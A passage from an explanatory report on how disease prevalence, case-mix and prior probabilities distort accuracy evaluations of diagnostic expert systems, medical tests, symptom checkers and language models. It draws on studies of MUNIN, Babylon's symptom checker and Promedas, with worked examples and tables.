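Suojanen and colleagues tried the approach on the 30 cases from the earlier evaluation. In the abstract, they report that specificity improved and sensitivity was unaffected, but they give no figures and don't state which prior MUNIN had used before. If MUNIN had used population priors, adding the reasons for referral should mostly have raised the probabilities of the diseases that doctors suspected, which would have raised sensitivity. A gain in specificity alone is easier to explain if the earlier priors were closer to those of a clinic.

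To see why, suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients. Doctors sent 200 of them because of weakness, and 20 of those have the muscle disease. The other 800 came with numb hands, and only one of them has it. The EMG finding is the same as before, with a likelihood ratio of 20:

| Reason for referral | Probability with the finding, using one clinic-wide prior | Probability with the finding, using the reason for referral |
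|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Numb hands | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With a cut-off of 0.25, the clinic-wide prior would produce about 39 false alarms. Using the reason for referral would cut them to about 7, while sensitivity would fall only from 80% to 76%.

Such an improvement is partly due to the referring doctor, whose suspicions are now part of the system's evidence. Anyone reading the result needs to know that it includes those suspicions. Otherwise, a doctor who sees a probability of 67% might raise it because the patient is weak, and so count the weakness twice.

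### Reusing the 30 cases

In 2001 the MUNIN team reported 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity for a revised network, again on 30 cases, apparently the same ones. They had separated diseases that the old network grouped as "diffuse neuropathy", made the anatomical pattern of each disease's findings more flexible, and linked carpal tunnel syndrome in the left and right wrists. The last change affects the priors. If 1% of people have the syndrome in each wrist and the two are independent, 1 person in 10,000 has it in both. If half of those with it in the left wrist also have it in the right, the figure is 1 in 200.

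The sensitivity can't be a share of the 30 patients, because 28 out of 30 is 93% and 29 out of 30 is 97%. The team may have counted diseases instead, since some patients had more than one. If the network found 33 of 35 diseases, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity would be roughly 81% to 98%.

If errors on these same patients suggested some of the revisions to MUNIN, the new scores will also be higher than the network would get on fresh patients. Middleton and colleagues set aside 15 of their teaching cases to avoid this when they tested QMR-DT. Testing successive versions of MUNIN on the same patients allows a direct comparison, but it can't show which prior suits a clinic, because the mix of diseases in the set was arbitrary. The original request for cases doesn't appear to have included patients with healthy nerves and muscles, whom an EMG clinic also has to recognise.

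Vingtoft, Fuglsang-Frederiksen and colleagues tested KANDID, a rival Danish-led system, in more natural conditions, using it in 159 examinations during ordinary practice at seven laboratories (*KANDID–an EMG decision support system–evaluated in a European multicenter trial*, 1993). The nine specialists agreed with its account of the state of nerves and muscles 81% of the time on average, but with its diagnoses only 61%. These figures aren't comparable with MUNIN's 94%, because they measure agreement with one examiner on a different group of patients.

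Agreement on diagnosis also varied between centres. Every Danish and Belgian examiner agreed with KANDID in more than half of their cases, while the English examiners agreed in half or fewer. Vingtoft and colleagues suggested that this may be because the centres differed in which diseases were common, as well as in examination technique, planning and the normal values used for comparison. They concluded that such systems can work away from where they were developed if local users can adjust them.

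A clinic prior may therefore be right for only one clinic. In the muscle-disease example, a laboratory that accepted patients on weaker grounds, with a likelihood ratio of 10 for referral instead of 100, would have a prior of 1%. The same EMG finding would then mean a 17% chance of disease instead of 67%. A system that used the population prior and recorded each patient's reasons for referral could be right in both laboratories, provided those reasons meant the same thing in each.

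## When sicker patients make a test look better: evidence from patient studies

Changing a diagnosis system's prior to suit a new clinic or an enriched test set is enough only if its likelihood ratios still hold for the new patients. The ratios may not hold if those patients are sicker or have a different mix of other diseases. There are too few studies of expert systems to show how often the ratios carry over, but researchers have published thousands of studies of ordinary tests, such as blood tests and scans.

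In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein challenged the idea that a test's accuracy carries over from one group of patients to another. They argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a study needs a broad spectrum of patients, both with and without the disease, and that a test can otherwise look too good at confirming disease and at ruling it out. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release into the blood, and a dye test for bacterial infection. Both tests looked promising in early studies but later proved disappointing. Doctors still often learn that accuracy carries over. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 tutorial, describes sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts.

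### One dipstick, two groups of patients

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) describes a study of a urine dipstick test in 366 consecutive adults with a possible urinary infection at a city emergency department and walk-in clinic. The dipstick detects nitrite, which many bacteria produce, and an enzyme from white blood cells. The researchers counted either one as a positive result. Before the test, the doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who didn't know the doctor's opinion then ran the dipstick and a urine culture, and the researchers used the culture to determine who was infected.

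| Doctor's estimate of infection | Patients | Sensitivity of the dipstick | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 107 | 92% | 82% to 98% |
| 50% or below | 259 | 56% | 3% to 79% |

The 3% is probably a misprint. If the dipstick had found 10 of 18 infections, for example, the interval would run from about 31% to 78%. The two intervals don't overlap, although the patients came to the same place and the same laboratory tested them. The patients with a high estimate had many typical symptoms, and the dipstick missed far fewer of their infections.

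A difference this large can substantially change the probability that Bayes' rule gives. Suppose the dipstick's specificity is 80% in both groups (an invented figure) and a patient has a 20% prior probability of infection. With the 92% sensitivity from patients with obvious infections, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 and lowers the probability to about 2%. With the 56% sensitivity, which fits this patient better, the ratio is 0.55 and the probability falls only to 12%. A doctor who used the first ratio would be much too confident that this patient had no infection.

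The result also suggests that a system shouldn't simply multiply the likelihood ratios of the symptoms and the dipstick, because the two don't seem to be independent among infected patients.

The study's abstract reports no specificities, but *Urine Dipstick for Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection* (Wright and Safranek, 2006) compares the dipstick's sensitivity and specificity across settings. Primary care had the highest sensitivity (90%) and the lowest specificity (65%). The paper also notes that the dipstick adds little in women with classic symptoms, because infection is already likely. The test is therefore most sensitive in the patients for whom it is least useful.

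### Accuracy in thousands of studies

If other tests behave like the dipstick, they should look more sensitive where disease is more common. Researchers have checked this with meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of one test. Within each meta-analysis, they compared high-prevalence studies with low-prevalence ones. They excluded studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, because the investigators in those studies had set the prevalence themselves.

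| | Analysis published in 2013 | Analysis published in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy studies | 416 | 6,909 |
| Meta-analyses | 23 | 552 |
| Sensitivity where prevalence is higher | no consistent change | higher |
| Specificity where prevalence is higher | lower | lower |

In the smaller collection of 23 meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis. The association with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of them. Specificity fell in all eight, while sensitivity rose significantly in only two. On average, a 30-point rise in prevalence would lower a specificity of 90% to about 83%.

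The larger collection had about 17 times as many studies, which may be why it also showed a change in sensitivity. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest prevalence, and the odds of correctly clearing a patient without the disease were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest.

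Such a test catches more of the sick, but its positive results mean less. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 8 to about 4.5, because false positives nearly double. One of the meta-analyses in the smaller collection, on CT scans for clots in the lung, shows a more extreme version:

| Prevalence of clots | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
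| 25% | 69% | 97% | 25.4 |
| 82% | 98% | 58% | 2.35 |

If a patient has a 30% prior probability of a clot, a positive scan raises it to 89%, based on the likelihood ratio of about 18 for that prevalence. A doctor who instead used the ratio of 6.2, from a group in which 57% of patients had a clot, would calculate 73%.

Adding more sick patients of the same kind doesn't change sensitivity, as the first worked example showed, so other differences between the studies must be responsible, rather than prevalence itself. The study of the smaller collection looked for these differences in the meta-analyses where accuracy varied with prevalence. It tested setting, referral pattern and several features of study design, but in six of the seven meta-analyses it could check, prevalence predicted specificity better than any of these. Poor reporting may explain part of this, since many studies include little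 information about their patients.

### Clear-cut patients and healthy controls

Evaluators who enrich a test set usually collect sick and healthy patients separately, a design called case-control sampling. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that this design tends to include people whose diagnosis is clearer than is typical in practice.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect in 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick patients divided by the odds in patients without the disease. Studies that compared sick patients with a separate control group had ratios three times (confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. A test with 80% sensitivity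 and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16. Tripling that gives 48, the ratio for a test with about 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity.

A 2006 analysis of 487 other studies produced a larger but much less certain estimate. Comparing severe cases with healthy people multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio by 4.9, but only five studies had done this, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The exaggeration was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Less extreme ways of choosing patients also affected the ratio. It was 1.5 times as high in studies that didn't take patients consecutively as in those that did, and half as high in studies that selected patients by referral for the test as in those that selected them by symptoms. The paper's suggested explanation for the lower ratio is that the most obvious cases, both sick and healthy,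 never reach the test.

Case-control studies don't always exaggerate a test's accuracy. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, a 2024 review, reports that excluding them left pooled sensitivity (76.6%) and specificity (98.5%) little changed. But excluding a few studies can't change a pooled figure much, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two designs.

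Problems with patient selection remain common. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, also from 2024, covers 308 quality-rated studies of tests for blood clots. Only 39% had a low risk of bias in every respect, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias from patient selection as high or unclear in 101. The exaggeration varies too much from test to test for an evaluator to correct it by dividing every odds ratio by three.

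### Why the patients matter

Severity is the simplest cause, because advanced disease is easier to detect. For example, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that MRI scans for ruptured breast implants were 14 times as accurate in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them.

Severity can also explain why specificity falls as sensitivity rises. Many diseases, such as diabetes, are diagnosed above a cutoff on a continuous scale, and people close to the cutoff are the hardest to classify. When the disease is rare, most people who have it are only just above the cutoff, so a test misses many of them. A test wrongly flags more healthy people when the disease is common, because many of them are only just below the cutoff. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a simulation in which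 shifting the whole population along the scale, with the cutoff fixed, changed sensitivity and specificity by about 30% and the likelihood ratios by a factor of ten.

Sensitivity and specificity can change without affecting how strongly a positive result indicates disease. For example, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 6 both for a test with 60% sensitivity and 10% false positives and for one with 90% sensitivity and 15% false positives. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, therefore reserve the word "bias" for changes that alter the likelihood ratios. They studied cervical smears in 1,781 women. Age, the study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus (HPV) all affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity, but only some of these, including the HPV result, also affected its likelihood ratios.

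Specificity depends on what the patients without the disease have instead. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) discusses BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, as a test for acute heart failure in breathless patients. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure in one emergency-department study, 72 had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. The test's specificity was 76% with those 72 included and would have been about 82% without them. These figures imply that most of the 72 tested positive, much as patients with disease B had the shared finding in the two-disease example.

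Doctors were unsure of the diagnosis in only about a quarter of the patients in that study. Among such patients, BNP had a sensitivity of 88%, compared with 90% in the whole group, but a specificity of only 55%. An evaluator who looked only at sensitivity would have seen almost no difference between the uncertain cases and the whole group.

Referral lowered a symptom's likelihood ratio in Druzdzel and Díez's hospital example, and it can even make a useful finding look worthless. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 1.0. The pain looks uninformative in this group because surgeons seldom operate on a child who doesn't have it. Selecting patients by a finding raises its apparent sensitivity and lowers its specificity,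 as also happens in the large collections.

Evaluators can also make a test set easier by dropping patients with unclear results. In two studies of bedside ultrasound for leg clots, with 146 patients in total, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 95%. In a third study, of 183 consecutive patients, the operator had to call each scan positive or negative even when the image was ambiguous. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies left out ambiguous scans.

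Finally, the reference standard, the method used to decide who has the disease, can be wrong. In a study of 212 people with severe coughs, researchers combined several tests and concluded that 27 had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of them, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, detected only 8. The genetic test was positive in 5 of those 8, so its sensitivity would have been 62.5% if culture had been the reference standard. The two tests tend to miss the same patients, so using one to check the other leaves many of those patients out of the calculation and makes sensitivity look higher than it is.

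Independent errors have the opposite effect, and can make measured sensitivity depend on prevalence. Suppose a test is perfect, but the reference standard wrongly labels 5% of healthy people as sick. If 50 of 1,000 people have the disease, the standard labels about 98 as sick, and the test's measured sensitivity is 51%. If 500 have it, the standard labels 525 as sick, and measured sensitivity is 95%. Moving to a clinic where the disease is more common would therefore raise measured sensitivity, but drawing extra cases labeled sick from the same records would not, because the share of wrong labels among them would stay the same.

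Errors in cultures may also have made the urine dipstick look worse than it is. *Reevaluating the true diagnostic accuracy of dipstick tests* describes a statistical model that treats whether each patient is infected as unknown, instead of assuming the culture is correct. The model estimated the sensitivity of the white-cell part of the dipstick at 98%, whereas a meta-analysis of emergency-department studies in which very few patients were infected had found 56%. Differences between the patients could explain part of that gap, and such models can overstate accuracy if they don't allow for errors that the dipstick and the culture share.

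### How severe cases can hide a low prior

A set full of severe cases can cancel out the effect of a prior that is too low. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease, and a diagnosis system uses one blood test with three possible results. All the figures are invented:

| Patients | Normal | Raised | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disease | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Mild disease | 30% | 50% | 20% |
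| Severe disease | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In the clinic, 80% of the sick patients have mild disease. The system's likelihood ratios are right for this mixture: 0.27 for a normal result, 4.9 for a raised one and 32 for a very high one. Its prior should be 0.20, but its builders set it at 0.05. The system reports the disease when the probability it calculates is above 0.50.

An evaluator tests it on 100 sick patients from a specialist ward, 90 of whom have severe disease, and 100 patients without the disease from the clinic:

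| Assumed prior | Sick patients tested | Sensitivity | True-positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (correct) | Clinic, mostly mild | 76% | 0.54 |
| 0.05 (too low) | Clinic, mostly mild | 32% | 0.29 |
| 0.05 (too low) | Ward, mostly severe | 74% | 0.51 |
| 0.20 (correct) | Ward, mostly severe | 97% | 0.79 |

With the low prior, a raised result gives a probability of only 0.20, so the system reports the disease only when the result is very high. In the clinic it would miss 136 of the 200 sick patients, compared with 48 if the prior were correct. But very high results are common on the ward, so the evaluator measures a sensitivity of 74% there, close to the 76% that a system with the correct prior would achieve in the clinic. The low prior also produces the high specificity of 99%.

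If the evaluator had enriched the test set with sick patients chosen at random from the clinic, sensitivity would have been 32% and the fault would have been obvious. Reporting the ward results by severity would also have exposed it. The system detects 80% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones, and weighting those rates by the clinic's mix of severe and mild cases gives 32%.

The sum of the probabilities is less helpful. In the test set it is 55 for 100 sick patients, which the evaluator could easily dismiss as the usual undercounting in an enriched set. In the clinic it would be about 89 for 200 sick patients, and enrichment could not explain that shortfall.

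## Symptom checkers and language models tested on written cases

Whoever writes a test case decides which disease the patient has and how clearly the symptoms point to it. The people who write a set of cases therefore determine its test prevalence and case-mix. Evaluators rely heavily on written cases to test symptom checkers, the apps and websites that suggest causes for a user's symptoms or advise where to seek care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of the advice these tools give on where to seek care. Eight used fictitious cases, and only three let patients enter their own symptoms.

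### Babylon's 100 cases

Babylon Health, a London company, built a symptom checker on a noisy-OR network like QMR-DT's, with an added layer of risk factors above the diseases. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) explain that its priors came from epidemiological data, including estimates of disease rates by age, sex and region. The priors therefore describe whole populations, not the people who use a symptom checker. Doctors estimated the link probabilities.

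*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 100 written cases. Independent doctors based each case on one condition from the system's list, which left out skin conditions, pregnancy and childhood illness. General practitioners then played the patients in mock consultations with the system and with seven hired doctors, who each saw 47 to 78 of the cases.

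The system and the doctors each answered with a short list of possible conditions. The system lists a condition if its probability and severity together pass a threshold. The team chose the thresholds using a separate set of written cases. A low enough threshold can partly make up for low priors, because improbable diseases still reach the list.

Razzaki and colleagues first counted every case equally. They then weighted each case by the number of people who develop its disease in a year. In the table, sensitivity is the share of lists that included the right condition, and precision is the share of listed conditions that were right:

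| | Sensitivity, equal weights | Sensitivity, weighted by incidence | Precision, equal weights | Precision, weighted by incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 80.0% | 97.9% | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| Average of seven doctors | 83.9% | 85.3% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| Doctor A | 80.9% | 52.0% | 42.9% | 24.6% |
| Doctor C | 93.8% | 99.96% | 53.5% | 47.0% |

Babylon missed 20 of the 100 cases, but those 20 carried only 2.1% of the weight. On average, the diseases it found were about 12 times as common as the ones it missed. Low priors for rare diseases would produce this pattern, though these diseases may also be harder to recognise. Weighting the cases changed only how much each disease counted, as changing the balance of cholangitis and hepatitis cases would in the liver network's tests.

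The weighted figures depend on very few cases. Doctor A missed nine of 47 cases, and those nine carried 48% of the weight. Razzaki and colleagues attribute the drop in Doctor A's figure mainly to one very common disease. Doctor C missed three of 48 cases, which together carried 0.04% of the weight. A single mistake on a very common disease could have sharply lowered Babylon's 97.9% too.

The weights are also similar to the data behind the system's priors, so the weighted test checks the system against roughly the frequencies already built into it. Real users of a symptom checker may have a different mix of conditions, since people with a cold may not bother to open one. Weighting also can't make up for patients missing from the test set. Every case had a condition from the list, so the precision of 83.3% isn't the chance that a listed condition is right for an ordinary user. Razzaki and colleagues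 warn against reading their results as real-world accuracy.

Even when a disease is missing from the system's list, the system may still send the person to hospital because of it. To advise people where to seek care, it multiplies each disease's probability by the harm that a given choice would cause, so a serious disease can affect the advice even if its probability is low. It also applies fixed rules for alarming symptoms. An independent judge rated its advice safe in 97.0% of cases, compared with 93.1% for the doctors.

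### The dispute over the results

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, argued in *Paper Review* (2018) that the study's cases included only conditions the system covered, and that the company hadn't explained how it had tuned the priors. In a second test, the Babylon team again used only cases within the system's scope, 30 of the 45 from an earlier study by Semigran and colleagues. The system put the right condition first in 21 of them (70%), while three doctors averaged 75.3%. Counting the other 15 as failures would lower the system's figure to 47%, though that would be harsh, since most of them concerned children or skin problems, which Babylon doesn't claim the system covers. But the team also excluded tetanus, which they had left out of the network because it is so rare in Britain. Leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero.

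Razzaki and colleagues state that they kept the test cases separate from those used in development, so Coiera goes too far in comparing the study to testing a program on its own training data. Coiera's statistical objections are stronger. The study included no significance tests, and Doctor B, with a sensitivity of 64.1%, lowered the doctors' average. Without Doctor B, the doctors average 87% sensitivity and 44.7% precision, ahead of Babylon on both, though by only 0.3 points on precision. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Babylon's sensitivity runs from about 71% to 87%, which is too wide to establish whether Babylon or the doctors did better.

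Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018), in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in *The Lancet*, saw no convincing evidence that Babylon's AI could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it "might perform significantly worse", according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). Among other things, they were concerned that doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms.

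Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied that the study was a pilot and deliberately covered both common and rare diseases, whereas real use "would strongly favour common conditions". Johri also said that, even without Doctor B, the system performed similarly to Doctors A and D.

The weighted results support Johri's point about common conditions, but weighting cases by disease can't correct for who entered the symptoms. A patient may describe chest pain vaguely or leave out a detail that a doctor would mention, and the findings then carry less information than the network's link probabilities assume.

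### A larger set and a different way to rank diseases

Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, tested a noisy-OR network from Babylon on 1,671 written cases. They argued against ranking diseases by posterior probability, because a disease can be probable just by being common among people like the patient, even if it has little to do with the symptoms. In their example, an elderly smoker with chest pain may well have emphysema, but angina is more likely to be causing the pain.

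The invented figures below show the difference, with a leak of 0.02 for chest pain:

| | Emphysema | Angina |
|---|---|---|
| Prior among elderly smokers | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Link to chest pain | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Posterior probability, given chest pain | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Probability that it is producing the pain | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Richens and colleagues rank diseases by a measure like the one in the last row, the number of a patient's symptoms expected to remain if the disease were the only cause left. They call this a counterfactual ranking. The network and its priors stay the same.

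If a written case is about angina, a system that ranks emphysema first is marked wrong, even if 51% of such patients have emphysema. Some apparent misses therefore come from the difference between having a disease and having symptoms because of it.

In a comparison with 44 doctors, the researchers gave the network lists of the same length as each doctor's. The doctors included the right disease in 71.4% of cases, the posterior ranking in 72.5% and the counterfactual ranking in 77.3%. They didn't weight these results by incidence, but they did report the average position of the right disease according to how common it is for the patient's age and sex:

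| Disease | Cases | Posterior ranking | Counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| Common | 413 | 2.71 | 2.32 |
| Uncommon | 546 | 3.72 | 3.01 |
| Rare | 353 | 4.35 | 3.72 |
| Very rare | 210 | 5.45 | 4.38 |
| Extremely rare | 18 | 4.22 | 3.56 |

In *Author Correction*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) added the missing last row and disclosed that they all worked for Babylon.

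More than a third of the cases involved a rare or very rare disease. The posterior ranking put the right disease at an average position of 3.8 over the whole set, but at about 2.7 for common and very common diseases. The new ranking moved the right disease up by about 0.8 places when it was rare or very rare and by about 0.4 when it was common or very common, so the gain would probably be smaller in a general practice than on this set.

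### Cases in patients' own words

The 45 cases that Semigran and colleagues published in 2015 became the standard set for testing advice on where to seek care. Fifteen of the patients need emergency care, 15 need to see a doctor less urgently and 15 can look after themselves. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), Kopka, Napierala and colleagues tried to build a set closer to what users ask.

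They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks of a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They drew posts at random and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those about symptoms a doctor had already diagnosed. They continued until they had filled quotas that matched the kinds of symptoms people enter into symptom checkers. This gave them 45 cases, almost entirely in the patients' own words. Two doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care.

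Accuracy on the new cases was much higher for 12 symptom checkers and five language models, but hardly different for members of the public. Two things had changed at once: the cases themselves and the share at each level of urgency. The published accuracy figures for each level fit a new set with 2 emergencies, 30 less urgent cases and 13 self-care cases. The middle column, a new calculation, applies each group's accuracy on the old cases to that new mix:

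| | Old cases | Old cases, in the new mix | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Members of the public | 60.9% | 62.1% | 62.4% |

Almost all of the language models' gain in accuracy came from the mix of cases. These 2023 models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, recommended seeing a doctor in nearly every case, so they were right on 95% of the less urgent cases but only 6% of the self-care cases. If the new set had contained equal numbers of cases at each level of urgency, their accuracy would have been about 50%, lower than on the old cases.

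The mix of cases explains only 3 of the 19 points that the symptom checkers gained. The new cases may have been easier for them, or the apps may have improved in the roughly three years between the 2020 results on the old cases and the new tests. Kopka and colleagues also had two students enter each new case and counted the answer as correct if either student received the right advice, which could also have raised the score.

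The rankings also changed. NHS 111, the British health service's online checker, rose from eighth to joint first, and Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh. Each set had only 45 cases, so chance could explain some of this movement.

A realistic mix makes it harder to measure missed emergencies. The language models' accuracy on emergencies fell from 67% on the old set to 50% on the realistic one, but the second figure comes from five models answering two cases each. The old set has 15 emergencies, so it is better for measuring how often they are missed. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably lacks rare and atypical cases, and suggest testing those separately.

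Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, have since turned this approach into a general procedure. Evaluators first define who will use the tool and for what, then sample at least 45 real cases that match the prevalence in that use. Next, they drop any case on which the better tools do no better than the weaker ones. Dropping cases could undo part of the sampling, because if every tool has a low prior for a certain disease, good and bad tools may miss it equally often, and the procedure would remove the case that exposes the fault.

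Even a well-chosen set of written cases has limits. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, El-Osta and colleagues (2022) ran 139 primary-care cases through three symptom checkers in 2,774 simulated consultations. They concluded that written cases help developers improve a tool but aren't ideal for comparing tools, and recommended studies in general practice instead.

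### Language models and hospital case records

How likely a language model is to suggest a disease depends on its training text and the wording of the question, rather than on a prior that someone has entered for each disease.

*Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* describes a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded, on 75 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The researchers took every case in sequence from the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2022 and November 2023, so they didn't choose among them. But the journal had already chosen which patients to include, and the conference cases that Heckerman and Shwe used had also been preselected.

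The researchers tried three prompts on 10 of the cases and kept the one with which the model most often ranked the right diagnosis first. In that prompt, they told the model to include rare diagnoses if they best explained the patient's illness. This is rather like raising the priors of rare diseases. It suits difficult cases published in a journal, but could lead to more false alarms in a general practice. The effect may have been small, since all three prompts produced similar lists of diagnoses.

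Microsoft's 2025 diagnosis benchmark, by Nori and colleagues, also uses cases from the journal. Such cases can show how often a model finds a serious disease, but not how often it would suggest one to a patient with a minor illness. Suppose two models each name the right disease in 80% of the journal's cases, but the first wrongly suggests a serious disease in 2% of patients without one, and the second does so in 30%. In a clinic where 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease, both would find 8 of the 10, but the first would raise about 20 false alarms and the second about 297.

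### Measuring a model that has no stated prior

An evaluator can still test how a language model uses prevalence by keeping the findings fixed and changing only the setting. The exercise test for heart disease from the start of this report would work well because its likelihood ratio is known. If the evaluator says that 30% of similar patients have the disease, the right probability after a positive test is 0.67. If the evaluator says 67%, the right probability is 0.90. A model that gives 0.80 both times is not using the prevalence.

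The evaluator can also leave the prevalence out and calculate what prevalence the model's answer implies. If the model gives a probability of 0.90 after a positive test, the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by the likelihood ratio of 4.67 gives prior odds of 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.66. The answer therefore implies that about two thirds of such patients have the disease, provided the model used the correct likelihood ratio.

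If a model gives only a list of diseases, the evaluator can fix the list's length and measure sensitivity on sick patients and false alarms on patients with minor illnesses. If the model gives probabilities, the evaluator can also check whether they add up to fewer cases of a disease than actually occur in a sample with natural prevalence.

### Cases written by a language model

Promedas is a Bayesian network that researchers in the Netherlands are developing for emergency departments. Like QMR-DT, it uses the noisy-OR rule. The thesis *PROMEDAS* (Hennekam, 2025) starts with a set of 37 cases. The network had put the right diagnosis among its top three in 22 of them. Some diagnoses appeared too often in that set and others not at all, and nobody could trace the cases to their original records.

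Hennekam had no access to real patient records for a new set of cases, so the language model Microsoft Copilot wrote 512 fictitious ones. A script picked the diagnosis for each case at random from 58 heart and circulation disorders, all with equal probability. Each disorder was therefore the intended diagnosis in about nine cases, regardless of how common it is in an emergency department.

The cases were evenly balanced until Copilot translated them into the network's vocabulary. It recorded 1,483 diagnoses, nearly three per case, including some from the patient's history. High blood pressure and a fast heartbeat appeared far more often than specific disorders of heart rhythm.

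The cases also left out the doctor's routine questions about each part of the body, so they probably contain too few negative findings. In a noisy-OR network, if a disease has a 0.80 probability of causing a symptom, the symptom's absence should cut the disease's odds to a fifth. If the record doesn't mention the symptom, the odds don't change, and competing diseases keep probability they should have lost. Hennekam also warns that there was no way to verify whether the links between diseases and symptoms in Copilot's cases were realistic.

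The project aims to exceed the accuracy of emergency doctors, which Hennekam puts at about 94% based on a review of diagnostic errors. But that figure depends on which patients the doctors see. The same review found that doctors miss 1.5% of heart attacks and up to 56% of spinal abscesses. The same doctors would miss 29% of cases in a test set with equal numbers of the two, but 2% in one with 99 heart attacks for every abscess. So a score for Promedas on evenly chosen diseases can't be compared with the doctors' 94%.

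### Patients as they arrive

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares urgency ratings from two language models and from nurses with physicians' ratings for about 1,500 real patients. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians in 76.1% of cases, the nurses in 53.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. As with Kopka and colleagues' cases, these overall figures depend on how many patients are at each level of urgency, so another department could get different results from the same models.

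A trial in Australia will test a Bayesian network during ordinary appointments. Martin, Sunjaya and colleagues (2025), in *Digital support for chronic dyspnoea management in primary care*, set out the plan for BREATHE, a trial of a system that gives general practitioners probabilities for 22 causes of breathlessness. Forty practices will take part, and half of them will use the system. Patients who book an appointment will get a text message asking about breathlessness, and those who have had it for at least four weeks can join. The team expects to screen about 12,000 people and enrol 400. (They expect 10% to be breathless and three quarters of those not to go on, which would leave 300. To reach 400, one in three would have to join.)

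This design avoids choosing patients by their diagnosis, but the system's priors may still not fit. The system's developers used records of 384,994 episodes of breathlessness in British general practice. The trial will look for Australians with long-lasting breathlessness, including people who would never have mentioned it to their doctor. Martin and colleagues note that most visits to a general practitioner for breathlessness are for sudden episodes. If the British records have a similar balance, the system may give too much probability to chest infections and too little to slower causes, such as poor fitness. Only 10 of the 22 diagnoses draw on the British data, and the other 12 rest on clinical knowledge.

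The trial's main outcome is how much patients' breathlessness improves over 12 months. This matters most to patients, but it won't show directly whether the priors are right. Doctors in the practices that use the system will see its probabilities before they settle on a diagnosis, so their diagnoses won't be an independent check. There will also be few patients with each diagnosis. If each of the 200 patients in those practices has one cause of breathlessness, the average will be nine per diagnosis, and there may be none with a rare one such as a clot in the lung.

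## How evaluators can correct for prevalence and case-mix

Even a trial that enrols patients as they arrive, like BREATHE, collects few cases of any rare disease, so evaluators will still need enriched test sets. They can correct the results afterwards, but the right correction depends on what they want to know. A clinic wants to know how a system would perform on its own patients, while a developer may want to know whether the system uses its evidence well.

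The one-finding example shows how the corrections differ. As before, 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have the finding. With its prior of 0.10, the system assigns a probability of disease of 0.50 to patients with the finding and 0.012 to the rest. The enriched test set has a prevalence of 0.50, but the target prevalence is 0.10.

### Reweighting the cases

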